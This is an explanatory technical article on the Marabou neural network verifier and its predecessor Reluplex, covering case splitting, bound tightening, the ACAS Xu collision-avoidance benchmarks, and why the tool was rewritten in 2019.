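# The Marabou neural network verifier: from the Reluplex prototype to Marabou 2.0

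## What problem does Marabou solve?

Marabou is an open-source program for checking neural networks. A user supplies a trained network and a property it should have, for instance that a slight change to a photograph never changes the label the network gives it. Marabou either proves that the property holds for every permitted input or returns an input for which the property fails. Researchers at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem develop it with colleagues elsewhere. It grew out of Reluplex, a 2017 Stanford prototype. The first version of Marabou appeared in 2019. Wu, Isac and colleagues describe version 2.0, which followed five years later, in *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

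### Networks and queries

A feed-forward neural network computes its output layer by layer. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each node in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and usually passes the result through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, and the trained network is an ordinary but very long formula.

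Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint. The first, and the simplest to follow, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, an activation function that computes max(0, x). A ReLU is active when it passes x through and inactive when it outputs 0, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. Everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so only the kinks make it difficult to verify.

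In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to an intruding aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An engineer would want, for example, the network never to advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead.

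A verification query describes a violation of such a property. In the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026), one of the tool's developers, asks whether, given a network N, a condition φ on the input and a desired condition ψ on the output, there is an x for which φ(x) holds and ψ(N(x)) does not. If there is, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the solver returns x as a counterexample. If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds, so UNSAT is the desired result.

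The robustness of an image classifier can be expressed in the same form. The input condition requires every pixel to be within some small ε of its value in a given picture, and the property is violated if some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

Testing cannot give the guarantee that an UNSAT result gives. Each test tries one input, but a network's inputs fill a continuous region, so any finite set of tests leaves some untested. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues considered even that insufficient to prove the absence of faulty behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks. A deliberate search finds bad inputs more effectively than random sampling, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

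A SAT answer is much easier to check than an UNSAT one, because anyone can run the returned input through the network. However, a solver and the software that executes the network may round differently, so an input close to the boundary may violate the property in one and satisfy it in the other. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, to deal with this, the organisers of the yearly contest between verifiers re-ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the input met the specification exactly but the output missed it by up to 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer did not count as evidence against a rival that had reported UNSAT. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to re-run, so a user must either trust the solver or have it produce a proof.

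### A network small enough to solve by hand

One input and two ReLUs are enough to show how a solver proceeds. Write b for the value that reaches a ReLU and f for the value that leaves it:

- b1 = x and b2 = −x
- f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f1 − f2

When x is positive, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, so y = x − 0 = x. When x is negative, the reverse holds, so y = 0 − (−x) = x. The output always equals the input. Katz and colleagues used a network like this as their running example, with one input, two hidden nodes and an output equal to the input.

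Query A requires x to lie in [−1, 1] and y ≥ 0.5. It is SAT because the input x = 0.75 gives b1 = 0.75, b2 = −0.75, f1 = 0.75, f2 = 0 and y = 0.75.

Query B constrains x to [−1, 1] and requires y ≥ x + 0.25. It is UNSAT because y always equals x. This means that the output never exceeds the input by 0.25 or more for any x in this range.

A person settles both queries by noticing that y = x. A solver has only the list of equations.

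### Linear programs and case splits

Without the two ReLU equations, either query is a linear program (LP): a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, with or without a quantity to optimise. Some algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, and the standard method, simplex, is fast in practice. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations, the tableau, which expresses some of the variables in terms of the others. When one of the expressed variables is outside its limits, simplex swaps it with one of the others (a pivot) and moves it back inside. The procedure ends with a solution when every variable is within its limits. It ends with no solution when a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can change in a way that would bring it back.

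The equation f = ReLU(b) does not fit into this scheme because it means that either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the branch of automated reasoning that deals with such mixtures of logic and arithmetic. In a typical SMT solver, a logical engine chooses which alternatives to try, and a theory solver checks whether the resulting arithmetic is consistent. Trying the two alternatives for a ReLU one at a time is called a case split, and each case is linear.

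Splitting every ReLU into its two cases would settle any query in principle, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n combinations. For the 300 ReLUs of a single ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues observed that this exponential growth also occurs in practice, and that a plain encoding of the either-or choices is usable only for very small networks. A practical verifier therefore has to avoid most of the splits.

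One way to do so is to track bounds, a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The solver doesn't need to split on a ReLU if the bounds show that b is always positive, which makes the ReLU active, or that b never exceeds zero, which makes it inactive. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use the common term "unstable" for ReLUs whose bounds still allow both states. Bound tightening derives narrower limits from the other constraints, and each split adds constraints that can narrow the limits further. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that once the solver had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined the states of all the others.

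A convex relaxation is a looser linear description of the ReLU. Suppose b lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The usual relaxation keeps three inequalities:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

These linear constraints form a triangle. The ReLU's graph makes up the two lower sides, and the third side joins the graph's end points. The triangle contains every correct pair (b, f), along with many incorrect ones. If the relaxed linear program has no solution, the original query has none either, and the solver can report UNSAT without splitting. Any solution to the relaxed program may be spurious.

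### Query B, step by step

In query B, both b1 and b2 range over [−1, 1], so the third inequality becomes f ≤ (b + 1)/2. The point x = 0, f1 = 0.25, f2 = 0 satisfies every relaxed constraint, because b1 and b2 are both 0, the triangles allow f1 and f2 to be anything from 0 to 0.5, and y = 0.25 equals x + 0.25. The point is not a real counterexample, since the network outputs 0 at x = 0, but the relaxation alone cannot rule it out. Whether the relaxation is tight enough depends on the property. The two triangles let y exceed x by at most 0.5, so the relaxation alone would have refuted y ≥ x + 0.6.

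One case split on the first ReLU settles the matter.

- Active case: x ≥ 0 and f1 = x. The relaxation of the second ReLU still includes f2 ≥ 0, so y = x − f2 is at most x. That contradicts y ≥ x + 0.25.
- Inactive case: x ≤ 0 and f1 = 0. The relaxation also includes f2 ≥ b2, and b2 is −x, so y = −f2 is again at most x. The same contradiction follows.

Both cases fail, so the query is UNSAT. The solver did not need to split on the second ReLU, so it examined two cases instead of the four that full enumeration would have required.

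Satisfiable queries can also have spurious solutions. For query A, the relaxed program may return x = 0 with f1 = 0.5, f2 = 0 and y = 0.5, which the real network does not produce. If the first ReLU is active, f1 must equal x, and y ≥ 0.5 then forces x to be at least 0.5. The bounds now fix the second ReLU as inactive, so any solution the linear program returns is a true counterexample.

Isac's tutorial summarizes Marabou as a loop that starts by solving a linear program. If the linear program is contradictory, that branch is UNSAT. If the solution also satisfies the activation functions, Marabou reports SAT. Otherwise, it splits the problem and repeats the loop on each part. The splits form a tree, and the query is UNSAT exactly when every leaf is. The procedure is sound, meaning its answers are correct, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Both properties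 hold for the algorithm in exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed and conceded that their implementation therefore could not guarantee soundness.

### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a query about a ReLU network is SAT is NP-complete. Informally, a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that solved every query quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

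Katz and colleagues argued for this in the appendix to *Reluplex* by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (a variable or its negation), at least one of which must be true. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's literals, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can compute this. An output node adds up the results for all the clauses, and the query requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

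The result stands, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) describe and repair in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One gap arises because the inputs are real numbers, not truth values. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts 0.5. When every input is 0.5, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, each clause comes out as 1, and every formula appears satisfiable. A later paper by Katz and colleagues fixed this gap, and Sälzer and Lange offer a different fix.

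The other gap was in the claim that solutions are quick to check. The 2017 argument was to guess an input and run it through the network, but it did not show that the guessed numbers have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Their guess is in effect a complete set of case splits. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, and if that number stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

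Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. These are worst-case results, but real queries are often far easier. Most of the changes between Reluplex and Marabou 2.0 are attempts to reduce the number of splits or the computation each one requires.

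### Timeline

- 2017: Katz and colleagues present Reluplex, which extends simplex to ReLUs and runs on the open-source LP library GLPK, at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV).
- 2019: Marabou appears at the same conference as a from-scratch rewrite with its own LP engine.
- July 2024: Wu and colleagues present Marabou 2.0 at CAV in Montreal, with a new default search procedure, optional proofs of UNSAT answers and optional use of the commercial optimiser Gurobi.
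- 2026: Marabou remains in use as a research platform, and Davis and colleagues build a new branching method on its latest version, but it is not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for that year's competition.

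## How did the Reluplex prototype work on top of GLPK?

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. That was a lot of memory for certified flight hardware, so in 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and three co-authors explored replacing the table with a neural network. The design later changed from one network to 45 small ones, which are quicker to evaluate and together take up less than 3 MB.

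The networks saved memory but were harder to certify than a table with finitely many entries. Julian and Kochenderfer worked with their Stanford colleagues Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill on a program that could prove properties of the networks. Reluplex relies on splitting on demand, a technique Barrett had earlier helped develop. It lets a theory solver pass case splits to the logical engine of an SMT solver.

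Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance between the aircraft, their two speeds and two angles as inputs. The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

### What earlier tools could do

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Pulina and Tacchella reached that size between 2010 and 2012 with networks that used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. They replaced each sigmoid with line segments, passed the result to an unmodified SMT solver, and refined the segments whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) describes much of the later work as an effort to extend such solvers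 to deep networks.

Two methods from 2016 could handle ReLUs or larger networks, but gave weaker guarantees. According to Katz and colleagues, Bastani and co-authors examined a small enough region around an input that no ReLU changed state within it, which left an ordinary linear program. Huang and co-authors replaced the region with a finite set of points, so their guarantee assumed that the network also behaved correctly between those points.

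Lindsey Kuper of Intel Labs, which helped fund the project, worked with the Stanford team. In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, Kuper (2017) blamed the slow progress on researchers' habit of using existing SMT solvers as black boxes. The Stanford team instead modified the internals of a solver.

### The method

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", treats the input b and output f of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate f = max(0, b). It repairs a violation by changing b or f, after a pivot if the tableau requires one, much as simplex repairs a variable that is out of bounds. The repair can push another variable out of bounds, which simplex then repairs. If Reluplex repairs the same pair too often, it splits on that ReLU. This limit on repairs, together with a suitable rule for choosing pivots, guarantees that the procedure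 ends.

Query A from the previous section (y = f1 − f2 ≥ 0.5, with x in [−1, 1]) needs no split. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The equation for y then gives f1 = 0.5, which violates the first ReLU because b1 is still 0. Reluplex raises b1 to 0.5, and the equations b1 = x and b2 = −x then give x = 0.5 and b2 = −0.5. The second ReLU's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5.

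### GLPK and the code around it

The program has three parts. The simplex engine stores the tableau and carries out pivots and updates. The Reluplex engine selects what to repair next, repairs ReLU pairs and derives bounds. A small SMT core manages the case splits.

Katz and colleagues wrote the last two parts and used GLPK for the simplex engine. GLPK, the GNU Linear Programming Kit, is a free C library by Andrew Makhorin of the Moscow Aviation Institute. The package description *glpk* also lists a branch-and-cut method, which solves linear programs with whole-number variables. Reluplex had its own way of splitting, so it needed only the simplex core from GLPK. It needed only the first phase of simplex, which finds some solution, because a verification query has no quantity to optimise.

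The Reluplex prototype required changes to GLPK itself. One change gave the Reluplex engine access to the equations that GLPK computed during the search, so that the engine could derive tighter bounds from them.

Each equation in the tableau gives limits for the variable on its left. If y = f1 − f2, and f1 and f2 both lie in [0, 1], then y is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1. In general, the upper limit uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of variables with negative ones, and the lower limit does the opposite. Most simplex programs compute these limits sparingly because it takes time. Reluplex computed them after every pivot for the variable that had just moved to the left side of an equation, and for the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. This was worth the time because it reduced the number of case splits.

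If the derived lower bound of a variable exceeds its upper bound, the current branch has no solution, and Reluplex goes back to an earlier split. It can often go back several splits at once. For example, if eight splits are in force and the contradiction follows from the fifth, Reluplex discards the last three together because they did not contribute to it. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

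The search always repaired broken bounds before broken ReLU pairs. It split on a ReLU after five repairs or related pivots, a number chosen by experiment.

### Rounding errors

SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors but is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Each pivot multiplies and divides numbers throughout the tableau, so exact numerators and denominators can become very long, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Katz and colleagues therefore used double-precision floating-point numbers.

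They limited the resulting errors in two ways. The program tried to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, a standard precaution in simplex software. It also kept the original tableau, which no pivot had touched, and every 5,000 pivots compared the current values with it. The measure of error was

E = Σᵢ |vᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼvⱼ|

where v stands for the current values, i runs over the variables that the original equations express, and cᵢⱼ are the original coefficients. If E exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt the tableau. It started from the original equations and took a short route of pivots to the same set of expressed variables. The new tableau had gone through far fewer operations than the old one, so it had accumulated less error. Most experiments needed at most two such restorations.

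These checks make a wrong answer less likely but don't rule one out. A small E shows that the current values fit the original equations, which supports a SAT answer. An UNSAT answer depends on every bound and contradiction derived along the way, and E does not measure rounding errors in those steps. For future work, the authors suggested replaying a solution in exact arithmetic and producing proofs that a separate program could check.

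### Writing and compiling a query

Reluplex read networks in NNet, a plain-text format. It had no file format for properties, so a user wrote the property into the program's source code and compiled it.

The user had to write a violation of the property as linear constraints. Suppose the network should never advise "clear of conflict" in some region. A violation then means that four inequalities all hold, with the score for "clear of conflict" less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If the property instead requires "strong right", a violation means that at least one of the other four scores is less than or equal to the score for "strong right", which the user can check with four separate queries.

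*PLNN verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), the code for a comparison of several verifiers, lists the steps to build Reluplex. A user configured, compiled and installed the supplied copy of GLPK 4.60, then compiled the Reluplex core, and finally the directory containing the property checks.

### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They arbitrarily chose two of the 45 networks and wrote eight simple queries, each asking whether some output could reach a given value. All eight were satisfiable. Each solver had four hours per query.

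| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz et al. attributed the SMT solvers' results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it did not need to split and timed out whenever it did.

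The comparison is good evidence that general solvers, used in the obvious way, could not handle these networks, but weaker evidence about what Gurobi could do with a better encoding. The encoding used a pair of 0/1 variables and a constant M for each ReLU, with M assumed to be very large. An integer-programming solver usually starts by letting 0/1 variables take fractional values. If both variables equal one half and M is huge, the inequalities that connect b and f allow almost any pair of values. Replacing M with the actual bounds of b gives the much tighter triangle relaxation. None of the eight queries was UNSAT, so the experiment also did not compare how well the solvers could prove that a property holds.

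### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

The main experiment tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all the networks. The times below are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | Holds for 41; 4 time-outs | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
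| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1; fails for 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 | 58,914 |
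| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time-out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder, on a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 | 88,520 |

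Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property in about 244 hours. The property held in 130 of them and failed in 36. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network on average, but property 6 took more than two days on one network. The deepest chain of nested splits, for property 8, was 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in the network.

A failed property did not always mean that the network was faulty. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" treats the 35 failures of property 2 as acceptable and the property as too strict, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to correct it by retraining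 the network.

The short descriptions in the table are much broader than the regions that Reluplex checked. "Near and approaching from the left" in property 5 means a distance of 250 to 400 feet and an intruder heading within a range of 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees). Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the intruder at most 0.06 radians to either side. Property 7, which timed out, covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full range of speeds. The authors gave the size of this region as one reason property 7 was difficult, since a larger region usually leaves more ReLUs undecided.

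The proofs also cover only one advisory at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next one. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the obstacles to verifying such a system. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of safe regions to check whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

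### Robustness tests

The prototype also tested one network for local robustness at five chosen inputs, checking whether any input within δ of the chosen one in every coordinate receives a different advisory. The tests used five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1.

At one input, Reluplex found a change of advice for δ = 0.05 and above within four minutes, and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025 and below. At another input, the network was robust for every δ tested, but proving this took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Kuper reran some of these experiments with similar results and tried further inputs. Faster methods for finding adversarial inputs already existed, as Kuper noted, so Reluplex was mainly useful for proving that there were no such inputs.

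Global robustness is a stronger requirement that covers all inputs. To test it, Katz, Barrett and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side, gave them inputs that differ by at most δ, and checked whether any output could differ by more than a chosen ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and Reluplex handled it only for small networks. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, September 2017), by the same five researchers, discusses robustness further.

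### Limits of the prototype and later versions

Reluplex supported only fully connected networks, in which every node receives a value from every node of the previous layer, and only the ReLU activation function. This excluded the convolutional networks common in image recognition, which often also contain max-pooling layers. Kuper expected the treatment of ReLUs to work for max pooling too, since the maximum of several numbers also splits into linear cases, and wrote in May 2017 that a version with more activation functions was under development.

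Other researchers could run the published experiments, but new ones took more work. Bunel and colleagues made their own copy of the Reluplex code to add experiments. They also wrote scripts to convert the ACAS Xu networks from the NNet format for the other solvers, and another set of test networks into NNet for Reluplex.

The extension *Leaky-Reluplex* adapted the code to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. The method suits this function well because, like the ReLU, it has two linear pieces that meet at zero. The extension's test case is the one supplied with Reluplex, with the constant set to 0.2. Users still had to compile GLPK 4.60 first.

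Katz and colleagues published a longer journal version, *Reluplex: a calculus for reasoning about deep neural networks*, in 2022. It reports the same experiments and corrects several details of the theory. In the 2017 rules, a split only required a ReLU's input b to be at least 0 or at most 0, and nothing in the linear program forced its output f to match. The journal version adds the equation f = b in the active case and sets f to 0 in the inactive case. It also corrects the running example, whose output equals its input only when the input is not negative, and closes one of the gaps in the hardness proof.

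By then Marabou had replaced the Reluplex prototype. The aircraft networks and their properties remained in use, and Genin and colleagues describe them as a benchmark for the verification community.

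## Why was Reluplex replaced by a new program in 2019?

Within about a year of the Reluplex paper, faster tools for the ACAS Xu networks appeared. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which works without a simplex solver. ReluVal calculates a range for each output from the ranges of the inputs. If the output ranges are too wide to prove the property, it splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again. It was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties in the comparison. On property 5, which covers a nearby intruder approaching from the left, Reluplex took almost six and a half hours and ReluVal took less than four minutes.

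ReluVal's successor, Neurify, needed 21 seconds for the same property, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). That paper also reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two networks on which the property holds.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) repeated Kuper's advice not to treat SMT solvers as black boxes. Reluplex followed this advice only in part, because it still used GLPK as its simplex engine. Marabou replaced GLPK with custom simplex code. Katz, Huang and colleagues presented Marabou in July 2019 in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*.

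### Two reasons for leaving GLPK

The first reason was speed. The team had observed that repeatedly translating queries into GLPK's form and extracting the results slowed Reluplex down. The search alternates between simplex steps and ReLU repairs, so even a small delay in each exchange adds up over a long run.

The second reason was that an off-the-shelf solver was too inflexible. A standard simplex solver usually sets variables to their upper or lower bounds. The solutions of a linear program form a region with flat sides, and simplex moves between its corners, where every variable on the right-hand side of the tableau's equations equals one of its bounds. This is harmless for an ordinary linear program, because if a program with bounded variables has any solution, it has one at a corner.

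With ReLUs, the correct solution may lie away from the corners. In the two-ReLU network from the first section, the output y always equals the input x. If a query requires y to be between 0.4 and 0.6, with x in [−1, 1], every correct solution has x between 0.4 and 0.6. But until a bound or case split connects the ReLUs' outputs to their inputs, the linear program's only equations are b1 = x, b2 = −x and y = f1 − f2, and x is either −1 or 1 at every corner. A solver that returned only corners would never find a correct solution, so the verifier must be able to move x to a value between its bounds.

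Katz, Huang and colleagues gave deduction as another example. The bounds a program can derive may depend on the simplex solver's internal state, including the current equations in its tableau. Suppose u = x + z and w = x − z, where x and z lie in [0, 1] and w is at least 0.5. The first equation gives u ≤ 2. After a pivot that swaps w and z, the tableau contains u = 2x − w, which gives u ≤ 1.5. A program needs access to the solver's tableau to derive the second bound this way. The Reluplex team had patched GLPK to reach these equations, whereas in Marabou the simplex code and the deduction code are part of the same program.

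### The new simplex core

The only task of Marabou's simplex core is to make the current values satisfy the linear constraints. It changes one variable at a time, along with every variable that an equation connects to it. The team chose three standard techniques for the core.

The revised simplex method avoids storing the full tableau. Write the equations as Av = 0, where v lists the variables and A holds the original coefficients. Let B be the columns of A for the variables that the tableau expresses in terms of the others, and N the remaining columns. Then

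v_B = −B⁻¹N v_N

and the matrix −B⁻¹N is the tableau. A textbook program stores this matrix and rewrites it at every pivot. The revised method keeps A unchanged, stores B in a factorised form that makes equations involving B quick to solve, and calculates only the rows and columns it needs. This suits neural networks because each node is connected only to neighbouring layers, so most entries of A are zero. It also makes it easier to remove rounding errors, since the program can factorise B again from coefficients that no pivot has touched.

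Steepest-edge selection is a rule for choosing which variable to move. A verification query has nothing to optimise, so simplex needs another measure of progress. *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* (2017) explains that the first phase of simplex minimises an auxiliary quantity, and that the constraints have a solution exactly when its minimum is zero. One such quantity is the total amount by which variables exceed their bounds. Suppose that raising p by 1 reduces this total by 3 but moves the whole list of values a distance of 10, because many other variables change too. Raising q by 1 reduces the total by 1 over a distance of 1.5. The simplest rule chooses p for its larger reduction, but steepest-edge selection chooses q because it reduces the total by about 0.67 per unit of distance, against 0.3 for p.

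A ratio test then determines how far the chosen variable can move before another variable reaches a bound. The two variables swap places in a pivot, ideally one that does not divide by a tiny coefficient. Harris' ratio test gives the program a choice of pivots by letting variables exceed their bounds very slightly. Suppose one variable blocks the move after a step of 1 and has the coefficient 0.0000001, while another blocks it after a step of 1.001 and has the coefficient 2. Under the strict test, the program must pivot on the first, but Harris' test lets it pivot on the second, which puts the first variable one ten-billionth past its bound.

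### A common interface for activation functions

Reluplex had ReLUs built into its search, so extending it to leaky ReLUs required changes to its code. Marabou's engine works with an abstract class, PiecewiseLinearConstraint, that specifies which operations every constraint must provide. Its four main methods are listed below, with examples from Katz, Huang and colleagues.

| Method | Result | Example |
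|---|---|---|
| satisfied() | Whether the current values obey the constraint | For y = ReLU(x), true at x = 3, y = 3 and false at x = −5, y = 3 |
| getPossibleFixes() | Changes that would repair a violation | At x = −5, y = 3: set x to 3 or set y to 0 |
| getCaseSplits() | The linear cases that together replace the constraint | For y = max(x1, x2): either y = x1 and x1 ≥ x2, or y = x2 and x2 ≥ x1 |
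| getEntailedTightenings() | Narrower bounds that follow from the current ones | For y = ReLU(x) with x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7: y ≤ 5 |

To add an activation function, a developer writes a new class with these methods and does not change the search code. The function had to be piecewise linear, because the proof that the search terminates relies on a finite number of linear cases. This ruled out the sigmoid, whose graph is curved everywhere.

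The 2019 paper claims support for arbitrary piecewise-linear activation functions, but the program came with only two, ReLU and Max. These were enough for many convolutional networks, since a convolution is linear and max pooling takes a maximum. With extra variables, Max can also express other functions, such as the absolute value of x, which is max(x, −x), and a leaky ReLU with the constant 0.2, which is max(x, 0.2x). Any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces is the difference of two maxima of linear functions, though this encoding enlarges the query.

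*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) used the interface to apply Marabou to networks built from the sign function, which jumps from −1 for negative inputs to 1 for all others. Each sign constraint has two linear cases, so the engine can split on it as it does on a ReLU.

### Tightening bounds

Marabou derives bounds at two levels, one of which is the single constraint. At that level, it derives bounds from linear equations, as Reluplex did, and uses each ReLU or Max constraint to derive new bounds from the current ones.

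Reluplex did not use information about how the constraints fitted together into a network. Marabou stores the layers and connections, and it adopted symbolic bound tightening, the main technique in ReluVal. This method expresses the lower and upper bounds of each hidden node as linear combinations of the network's inputs.

For example, let x lie in [−1, 1], and let two ReLUs receive x + 2 and x + 1.5. Both inputs are always positive, so both ReLUs are active, with outputs in [1, 3] and [0.5, 2.5]. A node in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. Calculating with ranges alone gives [1 − 2.5, 3 − 0.5] = [−1.5, 2.5], so a ReLU at this node would appear unstable. The symbolic calculation gives (x + 2) − (x + 1.5) = 0.5, so the ReLU is always active and never needs a case split. The range calculation gives a wider result because it treats one output as if it could be at its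 smallest while the other is at its largest, although both depend on the same x.

The symbolic method loses precision at unstable ReLUs, where no single linear expression in the inputs gives the output. At these ReLUs, ReluVal used plain numbers instead of expressions. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* identifies this as the reason ReluVal's output ranges were too wide. Marabou can recover some of this precision during the search by rerunning the analysis with the latest bounds and ReLU states. It then continues the search with any new bounds.

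### The main loop

The engine repeats a loop of five rules and always applies the first one that fits:

1. If it has repaired some piecewise-linear constraint more than a set number of times, it splits on that constraint.
2. If the problem has become contradictory, for instance because a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, it undoes an earlier split. If there is no split to undo, it returns UNSAT.
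3. If a linear constraint fails, it performs a simplex step.
4. If a piecewise-linear constraint fails, it tries to repair it.
5. If none of these rules applies, every constraint holds and it returns SAT.

The Reluplex paper gives Reluplex's repair limit as 5, but *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) gives it as 20. Wu and colleagues set the limit in Marabou to 1 for networks with at most ten inputs, so that Marabou splits much sooner.

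Query B from the first section shows why there has to be a limit. It requires y ≥ x + 0.25 in the network whose output equals its input, with x in [−1, 1]. Let s = y − x, so s must be at least 0.25. All variables start at 0. Suppose deduction is switched off and the engine splits on a ReLU after repairing it three times.

| Rule | Action | x | f1 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | s is too low, so simplex raises f1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
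| 4 | f1 no longer matches b1, so the engine raises b1, and x with it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Simplex raises f1 again | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | The engine raises b1 and x again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Simplex raises f1 again | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | The engine raises b1 and x again | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | The engine splits on the first ReLU | | | |

Each simplex step violates the ReLU constraint, and repairing it violates the linear constraint again. The query has no solution, so choosing different repairs would not help.

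Both cases of the split fail, as in the first section. If the engine tries the active case first, it hits a contradiction and moves to the inactive case under rule 2. The inactive case also leads to a contradiction, so no cases remain and the engine returns UNSAT.

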